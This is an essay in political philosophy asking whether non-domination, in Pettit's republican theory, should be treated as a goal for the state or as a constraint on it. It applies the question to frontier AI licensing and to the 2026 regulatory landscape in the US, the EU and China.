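# Non-domination as a goal or a constraint in the governance of frontier AI

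## Domination, AI licensing, and the difference between a goal and a constraint

Non-domination is an account of political freedom in which people are free when nobody has unchecked power to interfere in their choices, and unfree when somebody does, even if that power is not used. The idea goes back to Roman law, which distinguished free citizens from slaves. It returned to academic political theory in the 1990s, mainly through the historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit. Its defenders call themselves republicans or neo-republicans, after the Roman republic and with no connection to the American party.

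Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, is a new case for the theory. A handful of companies decide what these systems can do and who may use them, and governments are debating how far to control the companies. One proposal is licensing, which would legally require companies to obtain permission before training or releasing a frontier system. A licensing authority that answered to nobody would itself hold the kind of power that republicans object to. How much this counts against licensing depends on an older question in moral philosophy, whether a value like non-domination is a goal for the state to advance or a limit on what the state may do.

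### The benevolent master

Republicans usually begin with a slave whose master treats him well. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Republicanism*, the law lets the master do as he pleases with his slaves, even whip them for amusement, but he happens to leave them alone. If freedom is the absence of interference, as in Isaiah Berlin's lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, these slaves have a good deal of it, and more than the slaves of a cruel master. A slave who learns to stay on his master's good side even grows freer over time. Many people balk at that conclusion because, although the slave's life goes better, he remains at his master's mercy until someone changes the law.

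The same case arises on a larger scale with empires. Suppose a colony's rulers can govern it however they like but rarely interfere. If the colony wins independence and its new government passes more laws than the empire did, interference increases, yet few would say the country had lost freedom. In 1769, Joseph Priestley argued that the power by which the people of England could take one penny from the lightly governed American colonies would also let them take the last penny.

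*Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) defines domination in terms of interference. An agent interferes in a person's choice by removing an option, replacing it (for instance, by attaching a penalty to it), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. An agent who has the power to interfere at will, or more or less at will, dominates the person in that choice even without using the power. Pettit's example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets the worker speak at election time. The worker has some latitude, but speaks with the employer's permission.

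Interference can also occur without domination. In another of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on twenty-four hours' notice. When she asks for them that evening and he refuses, he interferes with her choice, but he is following her instructions. She controls his power over her, so he does not dominate her.

Dominating power is traditionally called "arbitrary", a word that can mislead. Power is arbitrary when neither the people subject to it nor rules they can enforce check it. The word does not mean random or, Pettit insists, unjust. A master with arbitrary power can act predictably and make wise and kind decisions. Discretion is not always arbitrary, either. Congress gives the Federal Reserve wide discretion, and republicans need not object so long as the bank answers to a shared understanding of its purposes and the means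 it may use.

Republicans disagree about what counts as a sufficient check on power. For the political theorist Frank Lovett, power stops being arbitrary when effective rules, procedures or goals, known to everyone concerned, reliably control it. Pettit and others want the people concerned to control it, directly or indirectly. An AI regulator that applies published criteria under a court's supervision might satisfy Lovett, but Pettit would also ask whether citizens have an equal share in controlling the state that runs the regulator.

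Pettit's 2026 paper makes two further distinctions that bear on licensing. The first is between the domination of a choice, which may always be bad to some extent, and the domination of a person, which is plainly objectionable and occurs when someone has this power over another's basic liberties. These are the choices that matter for flourishing in a given society, such as managing one's affairs, associating with others or entering into contracts. The second is between two kinds of possible interference. If an existing agent can interfere with you, that agent dominates you now. If such an agent might appear one day but does not yet exist, nobody dominates you yet, though you have reason to worry in proportion to the odds. Pettit makes this second distinction in reply to the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who argues that republicans end up finding domination everywhere. It also implies that the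 mere possibility of a government setting up an unchecked licensing office does not put anyone under that office's power.

### Private power, public power and the licence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) traces the modern distinction between private and public domination to the Roman distinction between the power of private masters (*dominium*) and that of the state (*imperium*). Private domination is the power of spouses, employers, corporations or gangs over other people. The republican remedy is law, above all criminal, employment, family and corporate law, together with enough welfare provision that nobody has to accept a master to survive. But a state strong enough to restrain private masters can itself dominate people, which is public domination. Republican thinkers have historically worried more about kings than about employers.

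Pettit's example of a public master resembles the licensing case. A town council hires life-savers to watch a beach. Pettit writes that they would dominate the beachgoers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim on their watch. He does not assume that they turn anyone away unfairly, and he does not deny that people drown.

An AI licence would put a public body in a similar position toward developers. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that in 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, floated approving AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves new medicines, and met resistance from the industry and other parts of the White House. Licensing is distinctive because the developer must wait if the regulator does nothing. Where the law requires only registration, published safety plans, audits or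 incident reports, the developer may go ahead unless somebody has grounds to stop it. A power to shut down a released model lies between the two, since the developer can start without permission but can continue only as long as the regulator allows it.

A licensor would have power most directly over the founders, engineers and investors of a few firms. Pettit assumes that the domination of a collective matters only for what it does to the individuals in it, so a republican should not object to the domination of a corporation for the corporation's own sake. Smaller laboratories that hope to reach the frontier would be under the same power, and customers would depend indirectly on decisions they had no part in. Whether this power affects basic liberties is open to argument. Training a model on a vast computing cluster is unlikely to count as a basic liberty, but publishing, pursuing a trade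 and using a common tool are stronger candidates.

A developer may also have private power over businesses and users if it can withdraw a model that the businesses are built around, or change on its own authority what the model will do for millions of users. Whether it does depends on how easily they can go elsewhere. A licence might check that power. The case for requiring one is strongest for developers who would rather not cooperate, because, as Just Security points out, a voluntary regime does not bind them.

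### What the law required in December 2026

Under published law as of December 2026, a company can train and release a frontier model in the United States or the European Union without general prior permission. China is harder to classify, and one episode complicates the answer for the United States.

American states have chosen disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must register with the state by that date, publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's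 SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds independent compliance audits, which will be annual from 2028 according to Tam's *United States*. Registration gives New York a list of developers, but they don't need the state's consent to release a model.

The federal approach was voluntary on paper. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. An earlier draft had 90 days, according to Lawfare. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting, as Jenner & Block's briefing *New AI Executive Order* stresses. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI companies signed in September, is also voluntary. A new Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton,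 is responsible for putting it into practice. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the Force told laboratories to report incidents. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation. If that organisation had the power to refuse permission, it would raise the republican worry about domination, in this case by a private body.

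However, in the same month as the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. According to the Center for American Progress, a policy advocacy group, this forced both off public access. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, a summary from a minor outlet, says the controls came in a letter telling Anthropic that it needed export licences for the models. On its face, an export licence governs transfers abroad and not training, but the controls still affected release, and the Center calls the result licensing that is voluntary in name only. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, also reports that within weeks of the order the government had used the voluntary system to shape the release terms of two of the most powerful models.

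A republican would be as interested in the procedure as in the outcome. Officials finished the testing framework in August, but the White House had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System* which models the system covered and who had access to it. Developers cannot hold an official to criteria that they have not seen. This power may not be wholly unchecked, since companies that have seen the framework may be better placed than the public and courts may yet provide a check, but it is much closer to the master's power than anything in the state statutes.

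The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would create a true permission scheme. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to covered models for 30 days, with a possible 30 more, before first release and after substantial modifications. Deployment would generally depend on their carrying out the agency's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported on 1 December that the bill was in committee, that Democrats were about to take both chambers, and that it was still unclear what their AI legislation would look like.

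Rival proposals would let a government stop a model without making every release wait. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes Anthropic's draft federal bill, which would allow the Commerce Department to block a model only by asking a federal judge, and only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that a California expert panel recommended in November that the state license auditors and that its officials have an emergency shutdown power for cases where a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. None of this is law, but firms already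 need federal licences for some inputs to AI, such as advanced chips bound for data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) places duties on providers of the largest general-purpose models. They must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines, and it may ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Like the American proposals for stopping a model, these powers apply to models that already exist, and a developer does not need the Commission's approval to train or launch one.

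China's rules apply to services offered to the public. Article 17 of the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI requires providers whose services can sway public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms. By 31 October 2026, some 1,245 generative AI services had completed the filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), and another 955 applications that use already filed models had completed a lighter registration with local offices. Whether filing amounts to asking permission is disputed. In ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang reports lawyers' observation that many firms now merely register, while Matt Sheehan reaches essentially the opposite conclusion. The answer depends on what officials do with a filing they dislike, which the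 count of completed filings does not show.

### The objection to an unchecked licensor

The republican objection to licensing needs little more than the benevolent master and the definition drawn from him:

1. An agent who can interfere at will in other people's choices dominates them, whether or not the agent ever interferes.
2. A licensing authority that may grant or refuse permission at will can interfere at will in developers' choices about training and release.
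3. So such an authority dominates developers, however wisely and sparingly it decides.

An authority that approved every safe model promptly and refused only the dangerous ones would still dominate, like the empire that rarely interfered with its colony. The domination begins when the authority acquires the power, before anyone applies for a licence.

Step 1 is the definition, so a critic has to attack step 2, which depends on the facts about a particular authority. Step 2 fails when courts, legislatures and published criteria check the licensor's power. The deadline in the American AI Security Act is a modest check, and the judge in Anthropic's draft is a stronger one. The objection therefore applies only to unchecked licensing, though its supporters may add that security agencies working from classified tests are hard to check in practice.

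Even where step 2 holds, step 3 is only a description. The conclusion that the state should refrain from licensing requires a further premise about how domination bears on what a state ought to do, and philosophers offer two quite different ones.

### Promoting a value and honouring it

The American philosopher Robert Nozick drew this distinction for rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If rights violations are bad, one response is to try to minimize them. Nozick called this a "utilitarianism of rights", which has the structure of utilitarianism but with the number of violations in place of total happiness. He thought it was mistaken about what rights are. If a mob enraged by a crime is about to kill people and burn part of a town, an official might calm it by punishing a man he knows to be innocent, and fewer rights would be violated overall. In Nozick's view, the innocent man's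 right is a side-constraint, which limits what the official may do in pursuit of any aim, including protecting rights.

Pettit (2001), who rejects Nozick's conclusion, gives one of the clearest statements of the structure in *Non-consequentialism and Political Philosophy*. He points out that both sides may prize the same principle. A consequentialist (someone who judges choices by how much good they bring about) uses the principle to rank possible states of the world and tells each agent to promote its realisation overall. An opponent tells each agent to honour it in the agent's own conduct, even when doing so leaves it less fully realised in the world. Pettit's example is a state facing a fascist group that, if free to speak, will stir up popular feeling and drastically curtail the speech of minorities. A state that treats free speech as a goal may silence the group for the sake of free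 speech, but one that treats it as a constraint must not.

On Pettit's reading, a side-constraint need not be absolute, since few rights are so weighty that nothing could justify a breach. It only rules out justifying a breach on the ground that it will lead to fewer breaches of the same kind by others.

Pettit adds that the issue is more pressing for governments than for individuals. An individual can seldom promote honesty by lying or peace by hitting someone, and examples tend to sound perverse. A state with police, prisons and agencies can easily be in a position to reduce some wrong by committing a smaller amount of it. Montesquieu thought that even the freest peoples had sometimes needed to suspend liberty briefly.

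Non-domination allows the same two responses. Imagine five farmhands, each working for a different farmer who can turn him out of his cottage on a whim. The government can free all five, but only by giving a land commissioner unchecked power over a sixth person, the village registrar who keeps the tenancy records. The commissioner could detain her whenever he liked, and she would have no appeal. He is a decent man and will never do it. Suppose also that the six cases are equally grave, nothing else important changes and no gentler method exists.

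Before the appointment there are five cases of private domination and none of public domination. Afterwards there is one case of public domination and no private domination. A government that treats non-domination as a goal appoints the commissioner, because total domination falls from five cases to one. A government that treats it as a side-constraint refuses, because the appointment would make the government the registrar's master. It may help the farmhands in any other way it can, but it would refuse however many of them there were and however good the commissioner's character. These verdicts follow from the structure of the two views alone. Pettit takes non-domination as a goal, but he would still not leave officials free to make such trades as they saw fit.

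In the licensing case, the person subject to public power may also hold private power. If the commissioner had authority over one of the farmers instead of the registrar, the total amount of domination would be the same. Some defenders of the constraint might then drop their objection, because someone who dominates others has a weaker claim to protection from domination. They would still have to explain why a small laboratory with no power over anybody should be subject to the same licensor.

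### Between the goal and the constraint

Few writers hold either view without qualification, and the intermediate positions differ on two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the state may allow some domination in order to reduce domination elsewhere, as it does with the registrar. The second is whether it may trade domination against other goods, such as wealth or safety. In the table, D is total domination, summed by some agreed method, and W is everything else of value.

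| Position | Rule | Create one case to end five? | Leave five private cases standing for a large gain in wealth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole goal | Make D as small as possible | Yes | No |
| Priority rule | Make D as small as possible; use W only to choose between arrangements with equal D | Yes | No |
| One value among several | Weigh D against W | Yes, if W is unaffected | Yes, if the gain is large enough |
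| Side-constraint | Rule out any option in which the state itself dominates, then choose on other grounds | No | The constraint alone does not forbid it |
| Constraint with a threshold | As above, until the domination prevented passes some high level | No, unless five is above the threshold | The constraint alone does not forbid it |

The priority rule allows trade-offs between one instance of domination and another, as any goal does. People sometimes mistake it for a constraint because no amount of money can justify an exception. One version puts preventing public domination ahead of preventing private domination. A government following that version would leave the registrar alone, but it would set up one unchecked official today to prevent two tomorrow, which the side-constraint still forbids.

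Treating non-domination as one value among several has a good deal of support, partly because making it the only goal has an awkward implication. A community could regulate its members' lives down to the smallest detail without dominating anyone, as long as it always did so under known and properly controlled rules, but hardly anyone would want to live there. Most republicans therefore give some independent weight to being left alone. Some rank the two values roughly equal, while others, including Pettit, give non-domination more weight. On any of these views, the objection to an unchecked licensor is pro tanto, meaning it always counts but other considerations can outweigh it.

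Thresholds appeal to people who would protect the registrar when five farmhands are at stake but not when five million are. Nozick mentioned that side-constraints might give way to avert what he called "catastrophic moral horror", and said that he hoped largely to avoid the question. Pettit reads him as willing to allow the exception while denying that it turns the constraint into a goal. But anyone who accepts the exception has to say roughly where the threshold lies, and then estimate how much domination a proposed licence would prevent, at least well enough to tell whether that amount reaches the threshold.

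## Pettit's argument that the state should promote non-domination

Pettit made his case for treating non-domination as a goal in *Republicanism* (1997), the book in which he gave the idea its name and worked out what it would mean for policy. The third chapter explains why people should want non-domination and what the state should do about it. Pettit (2000), in *Sommario per punti*, the Italian version of his own point-by-point summary of the book, boils the chapter down to eight claims. Four of them carry the argument for a goal:

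1. Non-domination is a more attractive ideal than non-interference. A state that maximised it would have to bring about three things that a state maximising non-interference could neglect: relief from insecurity, relief from having to humour powerful people, and an end to social subordination.
2. Because of these benefits, people have reason to want non-domination whatever else they want. It is what the philosopher John Rawls called a primary good.
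3. Individuals cannot secure it well by their own separate efforts. They do better by acting together through the state.
4. The most natural way to understand non-domination is therefore as a value for the state to promote, and not as a constraint for the state to honour. Republicans have generally understood it this way, and their tradition is at bottom consequentialist.

The benevolent master illustrates the contrast behind step 1. The state could let him keep his power if it aimed only to prevent interference, but not if it aimed to prevent domination.

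Step 3 follows from how people might protect themselves from domination. In the book's second chapter, Pettit describes two ways to achieve non-domination. A society can give its members equal power, so that each can fend off the others, or it can set up a legal system that stops them from dominating one another without itself dominating them. Pettit develops the second, so he has to treat the state's own power as part of the problem from the start.

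The argument is weakest at the move to step 4. Steps 1 to 3 show that non-domination is valuable and that the state is well placed to look after it, but someone can accept this and still think that the state must never make itself the registrar's master. Calling non-domination a primary good does not settle how a state should respond to it. The notion of a primary good comes from Rawls, yet Pettit (2017), in *Political realism meets civic republicanism*, treats Rawls's theory as the leading example of one that gives society a constraint instead of a target. The point about tradition shows that the goal reading is not a modern invention, but the tradition could have been wrong. Calling the goal reading "most natural" also leaves open the possibility that a less natural reading is correct.

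The book's sixth chapter sets out constitutional conditions for a state that does not dominate. It must govern through general, public and precise laws, divide power among several bodies, and make it hard for a majority to change the most basic laws. These conditions would work like constraints in practice, but Pettit derives them from the aim of reducing domination, so they do not show that he treats non-domination itself as a constraint.

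### Maximising, with conditions attached

In the summary, Pettit speaks of a republican project of maximising non-domination, but when he contrasts treating it as a goal with treating it as a constraint, he speaks only of promoting it. The difference matters because a government can promote literacy without being obliged to produce as much of it as possible.

The non-domination that Pettit wants to maximise varies in intensity and extent. Domination is more intense when the possible interference is more serious, easier to carry out and more arbitrary, and more extensive when it covers a wider range of choices. Pettit thinks several considerations favour putting the intensity of non-domination first. He also distinguishes subjection to someone's arbitrary power, which compromises freedom, from natural obstacles and properly controlled laws, which only condition it by limiting a person's options.

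Suppose that one AI regulator answers to courts and published rules and rejects a third of all license applications, while another answers to nobody and has approved every application so far. Developers under the unaccountable regulator have more options, but they hold them all at its discretion. On Pettit's ordering, developers under the accountable regulator are freer, other things equal.

Pettit calls a good egalitarian if the greatest possible amount of it tends to go with a roughly even distribution. Most familiar political values, including non-interference, fail this test, but he thinks non-domination passes it with respect to intensity. One reason to believe him is that security against other people depends on relative power. If a town's richest family acquires still more lawyers, private guards and influence with the police, it becomes a little more secure and everyone else becomes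 less so. Another reason is that people often share a vulnerability. In Pettit's example, a woman is fully free only when being a woman no longer marks someone out as vulnerable, which requires all women to be free.

People can enjoy non-domination with equal intensity but to different extents. A rich person may have a wider range of undominated choices than a poor one, and the republican state need not equalise their ranges unless the difference gives one of them power over the other. The state may also give children a narrower range of choices than adults for their development or safety, but Pettit says that it will tolerate no domination of them. In his scheme, this rule follows from maximising non-domination with intensity ranked ahead of extent, although it sounds like a constraint.

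None of this decides the case of the land commissioner. The six people lack equal protection with or without him, so neither arrangement is the maximum Pettit has in mind. The equality condition describes the best arrangement, but in the example that arrangement is unavailable and the government must choose between two bad ones. A maximiser who cares about intensity would presumably still free the five.

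### Institutions as antibodies

With most goals, the means are separate from the end. A government builds a hospital, and some time later people are healthier. If the government found a cheaper or quicker way to improve health, it could drop the hospital and lose nothing it cared about.

Pettit thinks that when laws protect people against arbitrary interference, this protection is itself their non-domination, rather than a cause of it. He compares it with immunity to a disease, which consists in having the right antibodies in the blood. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* quotes his claim in the book that people are undominated "from the moment that the institutions are in place". A working right of appeal against an AI licensing office would thus free applicants from domination by the office on the day it came into force, before anybody appealed, and even if the officials had always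 intended to be fair.

The distinction between promoting and honouring non-domination remains even if institutions are part of the value. A state then cannot pursue non-domination for the people an institution protects by means that contradict it, but the same institution can expose other people to domination. The commissioner's office constitutes both the farmhands' security and the registrar's subjection. The state brings about both at once, and it still has to decide whether security for five people justifies the subjection of one.

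The antibody claim still leaves a need for evidence. We need a laboratory test to find out whether a particular body has antibodies, and to find out whether a particular court restrains a licensor, we have to look at how it behaves. If judges always deferred to security officials, developers would have a right of appeal in name only. But the claim does rule out treating a licensor's good record as a substitute for the court's check.

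### The argument from imperfect societies

Twenty years after the book, in a 2017 paper on political realism, Pettit offered a different and more practical argument for the goal. By political realism he means the view that political philosophy should grow out of people's actual experience and help them to act. One of his requirements for a realistic theory is that it give citizens a common target to aim at, not merely a constraint they should all satisfy together.

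Pettit argues against Rawls, who asks what principles a society should live by, assuming that everybody complies with them. Pettit objects that people don't comply. Suppose that many wealthy people do less than their best for society under Rawls's principles. We can condemn them, but if that doesn't work, we need to know which of the remaining, imperfect arrangements to prefer, and Pettit thinks Rawls doesn't tell us.

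If non-domination is a target, we can rank regimes by how well we expect them to achieve it. Regimes differ in how likely they are to achieve it, for how many people, how intensely and over how wide a range of choices, so the ranking requires giving each of these dimensions a suitable weight. Pettit reads republicanism as "a target-centered, indeed consequentialist, approach of this kind". He admits that the ranking will be hard to carry out and sometimes impossible to settle, but he regards this as an ordinary difficulty, like those that arise when we compare how well societies reduce poverty.

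The probabilities here concern whether a regime will leave people under someone's unchecked power, not whether that person will use it. In the licensing case, the risk that courts will gradually stop scrutinising the regulator therefore counts against the scheme from the start.

This argument is weaker against Nozick's side-constraint than against Rawls. Nozick's constraint applies whether or not others comply with it, so the official facing the mob knows exactly what he must not do, even if he dislikes the restriction.

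Pettit's argument is stronger when every available option breaches the constraint against state domination. By his own account in *Republicanism*, this may be the normal condition of government, because no constitution eliminates discretion. Legislators have discretion when they make law, and officials and judges have it when they interpret the law. If some of that discretion always escapes control, every real state breaches the constraint, including the one a reformer would like to move towards. A defender of the constraint then has to say which breaches are worse, which means ranking regimes by how much they dominate. She needs much of the same evidence for this as Pettit does.

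### Why non-domination comes first

Non-domination could be a goal without outranking others, such as prosperity or safety. Pettit gives it priority for a practical reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his 2005 and 2014 writings, he argues that political doctrines work best when they concentrate on a few core values, and that the best values to choose are those whose promotion meets the widest range of needs.

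Pettit thinks that non-domination meets this description because it is what he calls a gateway good. Institutions designed to deal with domination will generally deal with many other problems too. To avoid depending on the goodwill of others, people need medical and social security, respect at home and at work, fair courts and a functioning economy. *Republicanism* adds that supporters of very different causes can state their demands in the language of non-domination. Conservatives can use it to ask for order and secure property, and feminists, environmentalists and socialists can use it to ask for much more.

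This is an empirical claim about how institutions work, and in the 2017 paper Pettit denies that republicans have to treat non-domination as a supreme ethical good. The case for putting non-domination first is therefore only as strong as the empirical claim. It would be weaker if promoting some other value secured more goods, or if protecting people from domination left an important need unmet.

Pettit writes that people are likely to care about domination when they do not face famine, pestilence or total chaos, and he describes the concerns that bring them into politics as something of a luxury. His point is about what people have the time and energy to worry about, so it does not follow that a state may dominate them in an emergency. But much of the case for AI licensing appeals to dangers of roughly this kind, such as engineered disease. A defender of an unchecked licensor could therefore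 say that the usual reason for giving non-domination priority no longer applies. A republican would answer that power granted in an emergency tends to outlast it, which is also an empirical claim.

The republicans Lovett and Whitfield (2013) seem to read the priority more strictly. In *Republicanism and Perfectionism*, a draft about whether a republican state may encourage particular ways of life, they sort republican theories by how central each makes the principle of minimising domination. They write that some accounts make the principle absolute, "whether as a side-constraint or through a stringent priority rule", so that other principles count only where they do not conflict with it. Other accounts treat it as one principle among several, with some priority in cases of conflict. A footnote gives Pettit's 1997 book as an example of the absolute kind.

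"Absolute" in their sentence can describe either a side-constraint or a priority rule, and the footnote does not specify which applies to Pettit. If it meant that he treats non-domination as a side-constraint, it would contradict the book's third chapter. If it meant that he gives non-domination priority, it need not, because a priority rule is still a rule for pursuing a goal.

Other evidence fits the priority rule well. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit says that being able to choose without interference is a recognisable ideal. As an example of when this ideal is relevant, he compares two regimes that do equally well or badly on republican grounds. This matches a priority rule, in which the lower-ranked value breaks ties. But he offers this as one case among many, and his general argument for priority is pragmatic, so calling the priority "absolute" probably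 overstates his view.

Lovett and Whitfield also give little reason to rely on the footnote. They say that the difference between the two kinds of theory does not matter for their paper, and they state the republican principle as one of "minimizing domination, so far as this is feasible", which is a goal. Rainer Forst is one philosopher who does openly present non-domination as a constraint.

### Enough security to look others in the eye

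In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit lists the ideas he introduced or clarified after 1997, including the primacy of the free person over the free choice and the need for tests of when somebody is free enough. The best known of these tests is the eyeball test. People pass it when they can look one another in the eye without reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere with them.

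The image already appears in the summary of *Republicanism*, where people who enjoy non-domination will usually all know that they do, and so will be able to regard one another as equals. There, regarding others as equals comes with non-domination, whereas in the later work it becomes the standard for deciding how much protection people need.

The 2026 paper makes that standard central. According to Pettit, a free person has "an adequate, equal degree of security" in the basic liberties, and the degree is adequate if it meets the eyeball test. The test depends on whether a person has reason to fear or defer to others because of their power to interfere, not on whether she feels afraid. A timid woman who fears a neighbour with no power over her is still free, while a brave worker who defies a boss who could ruin him is not. Someone who defers to a friend because he wants the friend's affection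 does not fail the test, since his reason is unrelated to the friend's power to interfere.

Pettit stresses that adequate security does not require absolute protection. The law has to define the basic liberties, but it does not always have to defend them. People may not need any protection against interference that would do them almost no harm, and in other cases social norms may be enough. For example, a rich man who could make life difficult for a poorer neighbour may hold back because the town would despise him for it. If everyone can see that this restrains him, the neighbour has no reason to be afraid.

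If a master's fear for his reputation counts as a check on his power, it may seem that a kindly master's good nature should count too. Pettit's best reply is that the master can stop being kind whenever he likes, but he cannot decide whether his neighbours go on admiring him. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the strength of the norm very important. An AI company that could cut off a small business might worry about its reputation with large customers but not about its reputation with that business.

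What counts as enough also varies from place to place. Pettit expects the list of basic liberties to change with technology and culture, so a choice that is optional in one decade may become necessary for an ordinary life in the next. Access to capable AI systems could become necessary in this way, and a developer's or licensor's power over access would then matter in a way it does not while the systems are a convenience.

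If there is a level of protection that is enough, the state need not maximise each person's protection. Once someone can look everybody else in the eye, a republican state does not have to make her more secure. The state can still pursue non-domination as a goal, because it can bring more people up to that level or closer to it.

The choice of goal makes a practical difference. Suppose, for illustration, that we could score people's security from 0 to 100, that 70 was enough to pass the eyeball test, and that a government could afford only one of three reforms.

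| Who benefits | Change in security | Gain in total security | Cut in the shortfall below 70 | People newly reaching 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A well-protected lawyer | 80 to 95 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| A tenant at a landlord's mercy | 40 to 50 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A clerk with a weak contract | 65 to 70 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

A government that wants the largest total of non-domination helps the lawyer. One that wants the smallest shortfall helps the tenant, and one that wants as many people as possible to reach the threshold helps the clerk. All three are pursuing a goal, and any of them might accept one person's loss so that others gain. Pettit would reject the first policy, and *Republicanism* suggests he always would have, since he thought that maximising non-domination required equal intensity. The words "adequate" and "equal" do not settle which of the other two policies is right.

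Pettit doesn't seem to have felt any conflict here. In the 2017 paper, he describes the eyeball test two pages before he calls the equal enjoyment of non-domination "a scalar value", which societies can achieve to a greater or lesser degree. The two ideas fit together if the test determines when an individual has enough non-domination and the scale measures how far a society has got in giving everybody enough.

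In his 2026 account, Pettit also requires the basic liberties to be compossible, which means that one person's enjoyment of them must be consistent with everyone else's. Trade-offs can still be necessary, because this requirement only limits which choices belong on the list. It does not guarantee that a government can protect everyone in those choices at once with the officials and money it has. In the example, the registrar's liberties are compatible with the farmhands' liberties, but the government still cannot protect them all.

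### Justice among citizens and the legitimacy of the state

The larger change in the later theory concerns the danger that a state strong enough to restrain private masters becomes a master itself. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit argues that state coercion need not dominate anyone if citizens share control over it equally.

Pettit now separates social justice, which covers private domination, from legitimacy, which covers the state's power over its citizens. In his 2026 terms, the first is horizontal and the second vertical, and the ideal of non-domination applies to both. Pettit says in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* that a legitimate state may fail to create a fully just society, and that an illegitimate state may create a society that is just in broad outline.

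The difficult question in choosing between non-domination as a goal and as a constraint is whether a state that freed enough workers, tenants and AI users from private power could thereby justify holding power that no one controlled.

Some of Pettit's writing suggests that it could. *Republicanism* uses a single idea of domination, which can come from private or public power. The 2017 paper, published five years after he separated justice from legitimacy, still encourages ranking whole regimes on one scale by how well they avoid domination. On such a scale, public domination can be weighed against private domination, and the commissioner would then be a good appointment.

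But the passages on legitimacy suggest the opposite. Pettit uses "legitimacy" to mean the moral justification of the way a state exercises its power over its citizens. He considers three possible sources of it: the benefits the state provides, the merit of the people who run it, and the fact that it does not impose an independent will on its citizens. Following the republican tradition, he rejects benefits, because if they were enough, a well-meaning dictator who gave his country just and efficient laws would be a legitimate ruler, which republicans found absurd. The dictator's laws protect his subjects from one another, which is exactly the gain at issue, but that gain does not justify his rule.

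On Pettit's account, merit does not make rulers' power legitimate, because the subjects of wise and impartial rulers still live at their rulers' discretion. Defenders of a strong AI licensor are likely to point to its technical expertise. Expertise may be a good reason to give an office a job, but on this view it does not make the office's power legitimate.

For Pettit, state interference does not dominate citizens if they share equally in controlling what the state does. This control does not require individual consent. A company founder who loses a licensing decision has no veto, and her share in controlling the regulator is no larger than a bus driver's. In his essay on republican freedom, Pettit mentions a "tough-luck test" alongside the eyeball test. Under a properly controlled government, citizens who lose out can attribute an unwelcome decision to bad luck rather than to a hostile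 will.

An elected legislature cannot simply give this control away. *Republicanism* already held that government is acceptable less because its decisions come from the popular will than because they can survive challenge by the people they affect. If Congress voted overwhelmingly to create an AI licensor and exempted its decisions from all review, the licensor would have a democratic origin but would still be an uncontrolled power. In the same chapter Pettit gives this kind of democracy priority over any statement of republican aims, including his own, which he treats as drafts of what would be likely to survive citizens' challenges. If a philosopher or an official calculated that the commissioner would reduce total domination, the result would therefore only be a proposal, and the registrar would be entitled to contest it.

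Pettit argues that, as far as legitimacy goes, reducing private domination cannot make up for an uncontrolled state. This departs from the simplest maximising view, on which only the total domination from all sources matters.

Keeping legitimacy separate from justice still falls short of making legitimacy a side-constraint. It does not settle whether a government may appoint one unchecked official to prevent there being two, since both options involve public domination. The government would make the appointment if it treated legitimacy as a second goal and refuse if it treated legitimacy as a constraint.

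Pettit also says that legitimacy comes in degrees, which fits a theory that sets a goal better than one that sets a constraint. His account concerns the state's exercise of power over its citizens as a whole, so one unchecked office in an otherwise well-controlled state may make the state somewhat less legitimate rather than illegitimate. He adds that citizens need not always try to overthrow an illegitimate regime, because the bad consequences of doing so may be a reason to work for change from within. He therefore allows consequences to affect how people should respond to illegitimate power, but he does not allow benefits to make that power legitimate.

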